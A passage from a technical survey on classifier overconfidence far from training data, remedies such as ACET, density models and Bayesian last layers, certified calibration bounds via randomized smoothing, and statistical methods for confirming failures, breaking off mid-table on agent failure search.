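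Many fooling images also worked on other networks. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to about 64% of the images. Evolution also produced images that fooled three different architectures at once, with an average confidence of at least 90% for 231 classes.

### Why confidence can grow with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a large family of networks must have such inputs if the inputs can be arbitrarily large. A ReLU network uses the activation function max(0, t), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. They showed that for almost every input x, there is a class whose probability tends to 1 as x is multiplied by an ever larger number α.

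1. Once we know which units in the network are active, the rest of the computation is linear. There are finitely many patterns of active units, so the input space splits into finitely many convex regions. Within each, the score of class k is vₖ·x + aₖ.
2. Follow the ray αx as α grows. A straight line crosses a convex region in one unbroken stretch, so the ray can't leave a region and return to it later. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one and stays there.
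3. In that last region, the difference between the scores of classes k and j is α(vₖ − vⱼ)·x + (aₖ − aⱼ). Take k to be the class with the largest vₖ·x. Its lead over every other class then grows in proportion to α.
4. The softmax probability of class k is 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−lead over j)), summed over the other classes. Each exponential tends to zero, so the probability tends to 1.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights v in any region. Identical weights would be very unusual in a trained network. "Almost every" excludes the directions in which two classes tie for the largest vₖ·x.

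Suppose a two-class network's score difference is 2a at distance a from the class boundary. Its confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−2a)), which is 0.88 at a = 1 and 0.99995 at a = 5. If all the training data lie within a distance of 1, no training example supports the confidence at a = 5. Temperature scaling only moves the problem farther from the boundary. With a temperature of 2, confidence at a = 5 falls to 0.993, but it reaches 0.99995 again at a = 10.

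Hein and colleagues also proved that, by contrast, a radial basis function network's confidence becomes nearly uniform across classes far from the data. Its scores are sums of bumps centred on the training examples. The bumps fade with distance, so every class has about the same score far from the data.

The theorem does not cover every modern architecture either. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exactness at Inference* that it does not automatically extend to smooth activation functions. However, a network they tested with one such function, GELU, also diverged from its target function on both sides of the training data. Many vision transformers also rescale their final features to a fixed size. This limits the scores and so keeps confidence from tending to 1, but the maximum confidence can still be extremely close to 1.

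### Pixel limits and searched noise

Pixel values are bounded, so an image scaled up far enough is no longer a valid image. The ray may reach that limit long before it enters the last region, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing about the classifier's confidence on valid images.

Hein and colleagues tested classifiers trained on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For random noise images, they searched for the smallest scaling factor α that gave 99.9% confidence. The median was 1.5 on MNIST, 8.1 on CIFAR-10, 9.9 on CIFAR-100 and 28.1 on SVHN. They then clipped the enlarged values back to the valid range, and between 98.7% and 99.9% of the clipped images still received confidence above 95%. At α = 8.1, about 88% of the values in uniform noise exceed the valid maximum, so a typical clipped CIFAR-10 image is mostly white with scattered specks.

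They also searched around noise images that they had smoothed to look less like static. The search took 200 gradient steps and could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Average confidence on the noise ranged from 0.46 on MNIST to 0.83 on CIFAR-10 before the search, and was 1.000 on all four datasets afterwards. The images still did not look like any class. Testing only the original noise images would have missed most of this overconfidence.

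### Unfamiliar inputs without a search

Classifiers are often less confident on unfamiliar inputs that nobody has optimised to raise their confidence. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied eight datasets with shifts such as added noise, sketches instead of photographs, and new types of product review. The easier it was to tell the new data from the training data, the closer the classifiers' predictions came to the average distribution of training labels, which usually means low confidence.

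Kang and colleagues' explanation is that unfamiliar inputs produce smaller signals in the later layers, so the network's constant terms dominate the output. This is compatible with the theorem, because multiplying an input by a large number makes the signals larger. They also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs. Even when confidence falls, the classifier may be poorly calibrated, because accuracy may fall faster.

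The fall is also too small to identify unfamiliar images reliably. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Li, Lu and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet models, including vision transformers and ConvNeXt V2. They set a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary ImageNet images and applied it to images from outside the 1,000 classes. The models accepted more than 60% of these images, averaged over confidence and similar scores.

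### Calibration when no class is correct

Because calibration is an average over a distribution, it doesn't constrain a classifier's confidence on inputs that never occur. If an input does occur but fits none of the classes, the prediction is always wrong. Suppose a ten-class classifier gives confidence 0.9 to 1,000 inputs, of which 50 belong to no class, and is calibrated on the other 950. It gets 855 right, so the correct confidence for the whole group is 0.855. If the classifier could recognise the 50, the correct confidence for them would be zero. But ten probabilities that sum to 1 can't all be below 0.1, so the lowest confidence it can give is 0.1, which requires a uniform output. A cat-or-dog classifier has to give a picture of an aeroplane a confidence of at least 0.5, although both labels are wrong.

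Calibration alone therefore doesn't justify uniform confidence, but there are practical reasons for it. Hein and colleagues call low confidence far from the data a minimal requirement for any classifier, because it can trigger a backup sensor in driving or a doctor's review in medicine. Nobody can list in advance every input that a deployed system will receive, and an attacker can supply one that would never occur naturally. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a security camera that accepts white noise as a face.

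The argument against is that class probabilities only estimate which of the listed classes is most likely, given that one of them applies. Li and colleagues note that an aeroplane can have features that separate cats from dogs, and a classifier trained only on cats and dogs need not learn that an aeroplane is neither. Low confidence is also ambiguous, because it can mean that an ordinary image contains two of the listed objects. When they compared such images with images from outside ImageNet's classes, confidence and similar scores correctly ranked a random pair, one from each group, only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

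Distance from the training data is also a poor guide to how confident a classifier should be. A cartoon cat is far from photographs of cats but still has a correct label, so a classifier that gave every class equal confidence would be underconfident. Rocha and colleagues built a task from a known rule, in which the training data were enough to answer 56.3% of the questions far from that data, provided the model recovered the rule. Distance-based measures rated exactly these questions as the most uncertain.

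The case for lower confidence is strongest where distant inputs occur in use and have a correct class. A model of disease progression takes time as an input, and a doctor may ask about a date years after the patient's last visit. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the theorem to this case. If only time grows, the patient's other data act as a constant added to the first layer, so the same proof applies. The paper reports that predictions reach their limiting behaviour just a few years beyond the observed time points. The patient will have some diagnosis on the date the doctor asks about, so confidence near 1 can be ordinary overconfidence, which could be measured with later follow-up data.

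### Training for low confidence

One remedy is to retrain the classifier on the inputs that a search has found. Nguyen and colleagues trained new networks with their fooling images as an extra class. For ImageNet, the median confidence of newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. For MNIST, evolution still reached 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of retraining. They suspect that the evolved patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits. Li and colleagues found a similar limit with ordinary pictures, where an extra class worked only for test images that resembled its training examples.

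Hein and colleagues kept the original classes and trained for uniform confidence on noise. Half of each training batch was noise, and the loss was

cross-entropy on the training images + average over noise z of max log(maxₖ pₖ(u)), with the first maximum over ‖u − z‖ ≤ 0.3

The second term penalises the highest confidence that a search can find near each noise image. They called this method ACET and compared it with CEDA, which uses the same noise without a search. Average confidence on the noise images found by the search was as follows.

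| Dataset | Ordinary training | Noise only (CEDA) | Searched noise (ACET) | Uniform confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.000 | 0.102 | 0.162 | 0.10 |
| SVHN | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.101 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.013 | 0.01 |

CEDA and ACET both gave almost uniform confidence on noise that had not been adversarially optimized, so only the search exposed CEDA's weakness. Test error stayed within about 0.8 points of the error with ordinary training. But the benefit did not always extend to real images. The CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence on CIFAR-100 images was 0.764 with both ordinary training and ACET. ACET networks are still ReLU networks, so the theorem applies to them. When Hein and colleagues repeated the scaling and clipping test, half of the clipped images on SVHN still had confidence above 95%.

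A related method, outlier exposure, trains a classifier to spread its confidence evenly across classes on a large collection of unrelated images. Li and colleagues found that it cut a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on altered images that still belonged to the original classes. Noise looks less like real images, so training on it may avoid some of this drop in accuracy.

### Density models

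Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, changed how the classifier computes its probabilities. Their method fits one density to the training data and another to a broad collection of unrelated images. If r(x) is the first density divided by the second, q(k|x) is the network's usual probability for class k, and K is the number of classes, the new probability is

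p(k|x) = (r(x) · q(k|x) + 1/K) / (r(x) + 1)

With ten classes and a network probability of 0.99, this gives 0.98 when r = 100, 0.55 when r = 1 and 0.11 when r = 0.01. The order of the classes never changes. Both densities are sums of bell-shaped curves, and Meinke and Hein make every curve in the second density wider than those in the first. Far from the training data, the first density therefore falls faster than the second, so r tends to zero and every class probability tends to 1/K. The same formulas give a certificate for a whole neighbourhood of an input.

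To test this, they took 200 noise images per dataset and computed the largest neighbourhood around each in which the density model's confidence could not exceed 1.1 times the uniform value. They then searched these neighbourhoods using 500 gradient steps and 50 restarts, counting a success when confidence exceeded the median for ordinary test images. On all five datasets, the search succeeded every time against ordinary networks and networks trained with outlier exposure. It succeeded at most 3.5% of the time against ACET and never against the density model, as the certificate guarantees. The density model raised test error from 23.3% to 25.9% on CIFAR-100, but by no more than 0.2 points on the other datasets.

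The neighbourhoods favour the density model because Meinke and Hein chose them using its certificate. On real images, the density model was no better overall than outlier exposure. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, it ranked a random CIFAR-10 image above a random CIFAR-100 image 94.2% of the time, compared with 95.3% for outlier exposure.

More recent work fits densities to the network's internal features. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a model that predicts the responses of single cells, uses a theorem that the evidence for a prediction tends to zero far from the data, under mild conditions on the network and the density. But a more accurate density doesn't necessarily detect unfamiliar inputs better. Li and colleagues fitted densities to ImageNet features and found that detection improved as they made the fit worse.

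### Bayesian last layers

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, left the trained network as it was and replaced the fixed weights of its last layer with a Gaussian distribution over possible weights. The classifier then averages its predictions over that distribution. For two classes, the averaged log-odds are approximately

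z(x) = μ·φ(x) / √(1 + (π/8) φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x))

where φ(x) is the vector of features that the last layer receives, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of its weights. Far from the data, the features grow in proportion to distance, and so do both the numerator and the denominator. The log-odds therefore level off instead of growing without limit.

In the two-class example, suppose we replace the weight of 2 with a distribution that has mean 2 and standard deviation 2. Confidence is then 0.78 at a = 1 and 0.83 at a = 5, and it never goes much higher, so its limit is below 1 but well above 0.5. A wider distribution would lower that limit, but it would also lower confidence near the data, which has already dropped from 0.88 to 0.78 at a = 1.

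Kristiadi and colleagues tested the method on noise images multiplied by 100. In four two-class tasks, ordinary and temperature-scaled networks had average confidences of at least 95.9%, compared with 50.6% to 67.5% for the Bayesian last layer. On ordinary images in the CIFAR-10 task, however, the Bayesian version was probably underconfident. Its average confidence was 76.4%, compared with 90.5% for temperature scaling, which fits confidence to labelled data.

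Their theorem covers only two classes, and the multi-class results were mixed. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the Bayesian last layer lowered average confidence to 17.4% for CIFAR-10 and 5.9% for CIFAR-100, but left it at 99.9% for MNIST. Making every layer Bayesian, which takes more computation, lowered the MNIST figure to 55.6%. None of these tests used a search to find the noise images with the highest confidence.

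The protection also weakens as training data accumulate, because the distribution over weights narrows. In the two-class example, the limit on confidence is above 0.999999 when the standard deviation is 0.2. Li and colleagues found that as they added training data, a Bayesian last layer on ImageNet features became worse at detecting unfamiliar images, and its performance moved towards that of the ordinary classifier.

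## Upper bounds on calibration error under perturbation

A search gives only a lower bound on the worst ECE within a perturbation budget. The white-box attack by Obadinma and colleagues, for instance, stopped at 0.187 on a network where their black-box attack reached 0.606. For any budget,

error found by a search ≤ worst error within the budget ≤ certified bound

The bound on the right has to come from a certificate, a proof that covers every perturbation in the budget, including those nobody has tried. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that many defences withstood the attacks their designers tried but later failed against stronger ones.

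A missing certificate doesn't prove that a prediction is fragile. Exact methods determine whether any perturbation within the budget changes a prediction, but as of 2019 none had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. Conservative methods can handle larger networks but may fail to certify a stable prediction.

Emde and colleagues used conservative certificates to bound the Brier score and the ECE. For each input, they need guarantees that the predicted class stays the same and that the confidence stays within a known interval. They get both from randomized smoothing.

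### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into a new one whose output changes slowly as the input changes. To classify an image, it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies, runs the original classifier on each copy, and returns the class with the most votes. A small perturbation barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can change only a few votes.

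Suppose the winning class gets a share p of the votes, with p above one half. Cohen and colleagues prove that it still wins after any perturbation with a Euclidean length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The proof looks for the least stable network that fits the votes.

1. Fix a perturbation γ. All we know about the network is that it gives the winning class on a share p of the noise around x.
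2. Among all classifiers that fit this description, find the one that loses the most votes when the cloud moves by γ. By an argument from hypothesis testing (the Neyman–Pearson lemma), it is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to γ.
3. After the move, this classifier still gives the winning class on a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖γ‖/σ) of the noise.
4. That share is above one half whenever ‖γ‖ is below σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Every other classifier that fits the description keeps at least as many votes, so the class still wins.

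With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. For scale, a radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 colour steps in one pixel, or 8 steps in each of 1,000 pixels.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each input to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. With this many copies, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ even when the classifier assigns every copy to the same class.

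Larger radii therefore need more noise, which makes images harder to classify. On ImageNet, a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 was 67% accurate, and 49% of its predictions were correct and certified at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1.00, accuracy was 44%, and 12% of predictions were correct and certified at a radius of 3.0.

### An interval for each confidence

A vote ignores how confident the network was on each noisy copy. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, average the network's class probabilities over the noise instead. The same worst-case argument then limits the averaged confidence z. For every perturbation of length at most R,

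Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) − R/σ) ≤ z(x + γ) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) + R/σ)

In practice, z is estimated from the samples, so the left side uses a lower limit for z and the right side uses an upper limit. Without sampling error, a confidence of 0.80 with σ = 0.5 stays between 0.63 and 0.91 at radius 0.25, and between 0.44 and 0.97 at radius 0.5.

This interval can be much too wide, because it allows for a network that has confidence 1 on some noisy copies and 0 on the rest. Suppose every copy in fact gives 0.55. The simple formula has a lower limit of 0.35 when R is half of σ, although nothing suggests that the confidence varies at all. Kumar, Levine and colleagues therefore use the whole distribution of confidence values. They choose levels s₁ < s₂ < … < sₙ, estimate a lower limit pⱼ on the share of copies with confidence at least sⱼ, and apply the argument to each level:

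z(x + γ) ≥ Σⱼ (sⱼ − sⱼ₋₁) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(pⱼ) − R/σ), with s₀ = 0

With 100,000 copies and a 0.1% chance of error, the lower limit in the example rises to about 0.54. When Emde and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10, the one based on the distribution gave narrower intervals throughout.

The two guarantees are slightly mismatched because the label comes from a vote and the confidence from an average. If the classifier gives class A a probability of 0.55 on 60% of the copies and 0.05 on the rest, A wins the vote with an average probability of only 0.35. In a two-class problem, the other class would then have the higher average probability, 0.65.

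### The certified Brier score

The certified Brier score is the highest Brier score that the intervals allow. Since the label guarantee fixes which predictions are correct, an attacker can only move the confidence values. The worst choice is to put each correct prediction at the lower end lᵢ of its interval and each wrong one at the upper end uᵢ:

certified Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ [cᵢ(1 − lᵢ)² + (1 − cᵢ)uᵢ²]

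Moving any confidence value away from its chosen end would lower the score, because the value would be closer to 1 for a correct prediction or to 0 for a wrong one. The three predictions below show the calculation with invented intervals.

| Prediction | Confidence | Interval | Worst value | Squared error before | Squared error at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 | 0.80 to 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.0100 | 0.0400 |
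| Correct | 0.70 | 0.55 to 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.0900 | 0.2025 |
| Wrong | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.3600 | 0.5476 |

The Brier score is 0.153 before perturbation and can be at most 0.263 afterwards. This bound holds even if an attacker knows every true label and perturbs each image separately.

### Why the ECE is harder to bound

The certified calibration error is the highest ECE that an attacker can cause within the radius. It has no simple formula, because a change in confidence can move a prediction into another bin, where its error may add to or cancel the errors of other predictions.

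Suppose the ECE has three equal bins, with edges at 1/3 and 2/3. Before any perturbation, the three predictions give an ECE of 0.333. The perturbed values that maximize the Brier score give a slightly lower ECE of 0.330, because they put the wrong prediction in the same bin as a correct one and the errors partly cancel. An attacker can raise the ECE to almost exactly 0.40 by keeping the wrong prediction just below 2/3 and moving the second correct prediction down only to 2/3, so that the two correct predictions share the top bin and the wrong one is alone in the middle bin. Checking the other possible arrangements confirms that 0.40 is the limit.

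This example has only four arrangements, since the first prediction can't leave the top bin and each of the others can reach two bins. With thousands of predictions, checking every arrangement is impossible. Emde and colleagues write the problem as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers:

maximise (1/N) Σₘ | Σₙ aₙₘ(cₙ − zₙₘ) |

Here aₙₘ is 1 if prediction n is in bin m and 0 otherwise, and zₙₘ is the confidence that prediction n would have in that bin. Each prediction must be in exactly one bin, and its confidence must lie within both that bin and the prediction's certified interval.

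They solve this approximately using ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers. Each prediction starts out split equally among all the bins. The solver then alternates between raising the ECE and penalising broken constraints, until nearly every share is 0 or 1. With 7,000 predictions and 15 bins, this took less than two minutes. They recommend running it from two starting points, the original confidence values and the ones that give the worst Brier score, and keeping the larger result.

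### Errors in both directions

Emde and colleagues call the solver's output the approximate certified calibration error. It can be higher or lower than the true worst case.

The upper bound can be too high because the intervals may be wider than necessary. The formulas allow for the least stable network that fits the samples, and the real network may have no perturbation that moves its confidence to the end of an interval. An overestimate would not undermine a safety guarantee.

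The approximate certified calibration error is not a certificate in the strict sense, because the solver may miss the worst arrangement of bins and return a value that is too low. In the example, a solver that returned 0.38 would have found a possible ECE but not an upper bound.

Emde and colleagues compared ADMM with gradient ascent on a differentiable version of the ECE, which replaces the sharp edges between bins with gradual ones. ADMM found a higher ECE throughout, by up to about 0.2, though the two were nearly equal at large radii. Gradient ascent also depended heavily on its starting values. A single set of ADMM settings did at least as well as the best of 2,000 gradient runs in 17 of 19 cases. Both methods search for the same maximum, so the higher result is better, but it could still be below that maximum.

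The certified Brier score gives a guaranteed check. The ECE can't exceed the average distance between confidence and correctness, and this average can't exceed the square root of the average squared distance. If the intervals are valid, it follows that

worst ECE ≤ √(certified Brier score)

In the three-prediction example, this bound is 0.51, compared with a true maximum of 0.40. For one ImageNet network that Emde and colleagues tested at a radius of 3.0, the bound is 0.814 and ADMM found 0.809, so ADMM came very close to the highest ECE that the intervals allow. For a CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 0.05, the bound is 0.302 and ADMM found 0.111, so ADMM could have missed the maximum by much more.

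All these bounds apply to the ECE measured on a particular test sample. Extending them to the true calibration error would require many more labels. Even without an attacker, the method in *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) needs about 10 million samples to bound the true calibration error to within about 0.02.

### How the bounds grow with the radius

The table below gives the approximate certified calibration error of four smoothed CIFAR-10 networks that Emde and colleagues tested. All four were adversarially trained in earlier work. Certified accuracy, the share of all test images on which the prediction is correct and provably stable, is in brackets.

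| Noise σ | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.20 | Radius 0.50 | Radius 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.111 (84%) | 0.279 (77%) | none | none |
| 0.25 | 0.172 (77%) | 0.205 (70%) | 0.413 (55%) | none |
| 0.50 | 0.180 (64%) | 0.303 (59%) | 0.336 (49%) | 0.510 (33%) |
| 1.00 | 0.227 (43%) | 0.242 (41%) | 0.351 (37%) | 0.467 (30%) |

Networks with little noise have the lowest bounds at small radii but soon reach the limit of about 3.8σ, beyond which they have no certificate. More noise makes the bound grow more slowly but lowers accuracy. The certified Brier score shows the same trade-off. In a separate test on ImageNet, the score roughly doubled by a radius of 0.25 for networks with little noise and rose by less than half for those with more.

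The bounds in the table are informative because they are all well below the ceiling that depends only on accuracy, which is at least 0.9 with ten classes. But the certificate at a radius of 1.00 offers little reassurance, because it allows an ECE of 0.467, which would make the confidence nearly useless.

The bounds also leave out every prediction whose label the method can't certify at that radius, so each column covers a different set of images, and the set shrinks as the radius grows. Suppose 60% of predictions have a certificate and their certified Brier score is 0.21. The remaining 40% could all become wrong with confidence near 1, so the upper bound for the whole test set is 0.6 × 0.21 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.526. When Emde and colleagues followed one fixed set of images that were certifiable at every radius, the Brier bound for that set was much lower and grew little at small and medium radii.

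Training can lower the bounds, and Emde and colleagues designed a method for this, adversarial calibration training.

### *CalCErt* on medical images

*CalCErt* avoids smoothing and works directly on an existing classifier. It gives a separate bound for each confidence bin:

calibration error of bin k under perturbation ≤ Calₖ + εₖ + LₖR

Calₖ is the bin's gap between accuracy and confidence on unperturbed images. εₖ allows for sampling error and, by Hoeffding's inequality, is √(ln 40 / (2m)) for m images and a 5% chance of failure. Lₖ is the maximum rate at which confidence changes around any image in the bin, so LₖR limits how far the mean confidence can move. The bound covers only images far enough from the bin's edges that the perturbation shouldn't push them out.

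Suppose a bin has 100 images and a measured gap of 0.03 between confidence and accuracy, and confidence changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance. At a perturbation radius of 0.1, the bound is 0.03 + 0.136 + 0.05 = 0.216. Most of this is the 0.136 allowance for sampling error, which is large because the bin has only 100 images.

The formula would be a certificate if Lₖ were a proven upper bound on the slope throughout the ball, but *CalCErt* uses the slope at the original image. Confidence often levels off near 1, so the slope can be small at that image and much larger nearby. For example, if a two-class classifier's log-odds fall by 40 per unit of distance, the slope at confidence 0.99 is about 0.4, which predicts a change of 0.04 within a radius of 0.1. The confidence can actually fall to 0.64.

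The sampling term also doesn't limit how many predictions an attacker can flip. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which only limits the difference between accuracy on a random sample and its expected value. A prediction couldn't flip if its confidence stayed above 0.5, but the method doesn't prove that it does.

The experiments used 11 tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images, including images of blood cells, skin lesions and retinas. The researchers tested three sizes of vision transformer and a ResNet-18 against random noise and four standard attacks, all at a radius of 0.1. They computed the bounds on validation images and checked them on test images.

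On the eight tasks where the validation and test images were similar, the bound held for 90% to 99% of bins. Two simpler methods used the calibration error measured on perturbed validation images as the bound, which usually held for 34% to 48% of bins. Frequent failures are expected because these methods leave no margin for sampling error. On three organ-scan tasks, where the test images differed from the validation images, the original bound held less often. For the ResNet-18, it held for only 23% to 57% of bins.

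A bound that fails in up to a tenth of bins is a useful estimate but not a guarantee. The attacks also targeted labels rather than calibration, so an attack on calibration might break the bound more often. The bounds were also loose, differing from the measured calibration error by 0.44 to 0.59 on average for the ResNet-18 on the eight similar tasks.

The method in *CalCErt* takes far less computation than that of Emde and colleagues, needs no noise or retraining, and identifies which confidence levels are most at risk. However, it replaces the proven limit on confidence with an approximation. *CalCErt* describes the method as an exploratory first step.

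### Cost and coverage

Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image with 100,000 noisy copies, and 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. At the ImageNet speed, certifying all 50,000 validation images would take one graphics processor about 64 days. Emde and colleagues used roughly 5,000 processor hours, about 3,200 of them for smoothing.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, reduce computation by replacing the certificate with a simpler test that gives a weaker guarantee, such as whether confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold on unlabelled images so that, on average, for at most 5% of all future inputs, an attacker flips the prediction and the input still passes the test. Among inputs with flipped predictions, the share that pass could be much higher than 5%. On ImageNet at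 a radius of 0.14, 56% of images passed the test with one run of the network each, while smoothing certified 70% with 1,950 runs each. Both methods also need 50 runs per image to choose the label. The guarantee covers labels but not confidence, and it doesn't hold for every class or subgroup, so failures could be concentrated in one group of inputs.

The certified radii are also small compared with ordinary changes to an image. Brightening every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 10 steps out of 255 moves it a Euclidean distance of about 15, while the largest radius Emde and colleagues certified was 3.0. Their own ImageNet attack, which changed each value by up to 2/255, could move an image by about 3.04, just over that limit. The attack also targeted a network without smoothing, to which these certificates don't apply.

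The certificates apply only within the balls around the tested images, so they don't cover a new camera, an unfamiliar disease or an input far from the training data. Even within the balls, a bound on the ECE limits only an average. At a radius of zero, the bound is the ordinary ECE, which was zero in the earlier example even though the classifier was overconfident by 15 points on group B.

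## What a search result and a held-out estimate each prove

A held-out estimate describes an average. If 5,000 randomly chosen scans from a hospital give an ECE of 0.01, confidence roughly matches accuracy at each confidence level for patients like those in the sample. A search result shows that a failure exists. If a search finds a scan misdiagnosed at confidence 0.97, the hospital knows that such errors can happen, but not how often to expect them.

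A search result and a held-out estimate also prove different things when no failure turns up. If 5,000 random held-out inputs include no failure of a certain kind, an analyst can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about 3 in 5,000 inputs. Most unsuccessful searches give no such limit, because they don't pick inputs with known probabilities.

### A rare region in a large test set

Suppose 0.1% of inputs belong to a region where the classifier's confidence is 0.9 but its accuracy is 0.5. The region adds at most 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.0004 to the ECE. That is far too little to notice, because with 5,000 examples, even a perfectly calibrated version of the two-bin classifier in the first worked example would have an ECE of about 0.005 by chance.

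A test set of 5,000 inputs contains about five from the region. The classifier will get two or three of them wrong, while its confidence of 0.9 implies an average of 0.5 errors. If 1,000 other predictions also have confidence 0.9, about 100 of those will be wrong, give or take 10, so two extra errors don't stand out. Even an analyst who knew where the region was would have only about five labels to judge it by.

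The region can still matter in practice. Out of a million predictions, about 1,000 come from it, and 500 of those are wrong instead of the expected 100. Four hundred extra confident errors might be harmless in an app that sorts photographs but unacceptable in one that screens for cancer.

### Groups that look bad by chance

Searching labelled data can also lead to the opposite mistake of reporting a miscalibrated region where there is none. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated in each of 100 groups, and each group has 50 labelled inputs at confidence 0.9. A typical group has 5 errors. The worst of the 100 has about 11 on average, so it looks overconfident by about 12 points. The chance that at least one group looks overconfident by 10 points or more is 92%, compared with 2.5% for a single group chosen in advance.

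The problem shrinks slowly as groups get larger. With 200 labels in each group, the worst one would still look overconfident by about 6 points. Real searches may also compare far more than 100 groups. For example, combinations of four attributes chosen from a hundred can define 63 million groups.

A search that ranks inputs without using labels, such as ranking by adversarial distance, avoids this problem. The errors among the first 20 predictions on Kaggle13 were therefore fair evidence about the most fragile predictions. But the description "dogs with light fur" came from looking at the errors, so it needs a separate test.

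### Confirming a region with fresh labels

The remedy is to fix the region first and then collect new evidence about it.

1. Write down a rule that decides from the input alone whether it belongs to the region.
2. Use the rule to pick new inputs at random from the region, leaving out any that the search used.
3. Get their true labels and count the errors.
4. Compare the count with the number that the confidence values imply.

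If a classifier is calibrated in a region where its confidence is 0.9, it should make about 2 errors on 20 freshly labelled inputs, and the chance of seven or more is about 0.24%. If its accuracy there is really 0.5, it makes seven or more errors 94% of the time, so 20 labels are usually enough to confirm a failure this large. An analyst who tests ten candidate regions and flags those with seven or more errors has at most about a 2.4% chance of any false alarm. The test by Feng and colleagues also relies on fresh labels, which it gets by splitting the labelled data in two.

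Twenty labels give only a rough estimate of the gap between confidence and accuracy. If the classifier reports 90% confidence and 10 of the 20 predictions are wrong, a 95% interval for accuracy runs from 27% to 73%, so the classifier could be overconfident by 17 to 63 points.

The next step, estimating how often the region occurs in use, takes no labels. Applying the rule to 100,000 logged inputs would find about 100 members of the region and put its share between roughly 0.08% and 0.12%. The log also supplies inputs for the confirmation test. About 20,000 logged inputs contain 20 members, and only those 20 need labels. Multiplying the region's share by the gap gives the extra errors per prediction, here 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.0004.

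If the region is a small ball around a perturbed image, the log may contain no inputs from it. The analyst can then say only that the region probably makes up fewer than 3 in 100,000 inputs.

### Importance weighting

Importance weighting combines search and estimation by correcting for the way the search picked its inputs. Let p(x) be the probability of an input in ordinary use, q(x) the probability that the search picks it, and c(x) a result such as 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Then

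average of c(x) in ordinary use = average of c(x) · p(x)/q(x) over searched inputs

Suppose an analyst labels 100 random inputs from the rare region and 100 from everywhere else, where the classifier is 90% accurate. The region makes up half the labelled inputs instead of 0.1%, so each of its results gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The others get 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. If 50 predictions in the region are wrong and 10 outside it, the weighted error rate is

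(50 × 0.002 + 10 × 1.998) / 200 = 0.1004

This is the true error rate. Without weights, the estimate would be 60/200 = 0.30.

The weighted estimate has a standard error of about 3.0 points, compared with 2.1 points if all 200 labeled inputs were sampled at random. The analyst estimates the average less precisely but gets 100 labels from a region where random sampling would usually provide none. Importance weighting improves the estimate of the average only when the search concentrates on inputs that contribute much of that average.

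The method also needs q(x) to be above zero wherever a failure could occur. A search that always takes the highest-ranked inputs has no chance of selecting the rest, and weighting cannot make up for the missing results.

### Failure search with a learned proposal

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (*Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, 2018) applied importance weighting to failures that random tests almost never find. They tested agents in simulators rather than testing classifiers. One agent drove a car and failed if it hit a wall, and the other controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell. The input x is the starting condition, such as the shape of the track.

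1. During training, record each starting condition and whether the agent failed. Early versions of the agent fail far more often, so they provide many examples.
2. Train a network f(x) on these records to predict the probability of failure.
3. To find a failure, draw many starting conditions at random, run the finished agent on the one with the highest f(x), and repeat until it fails.
4. To estimate the failure rate, draw starting conditions at random and keep each one with probability √f(x). Run the agent on those it keeps, and give each failure a weight proportional to 1/√f(x).

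The square root comes from minimising the variance of the estimate. If f*(x) is the true probability of failure, the part of the variance that depends on q is the sum of p(x)² f*(x)/q(x) over all inputs. This sum is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f*(x). A starting condition that is 100 times as likely to cause a failure should therefore get 10 times as many tests, relative to how often it occurs.

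The table shows how many test runs each task took. The first two rows are medians over five agents. The last two give the runs needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, 95% of the time.

| Task and method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, random tests | 1,000 | 110,000 |
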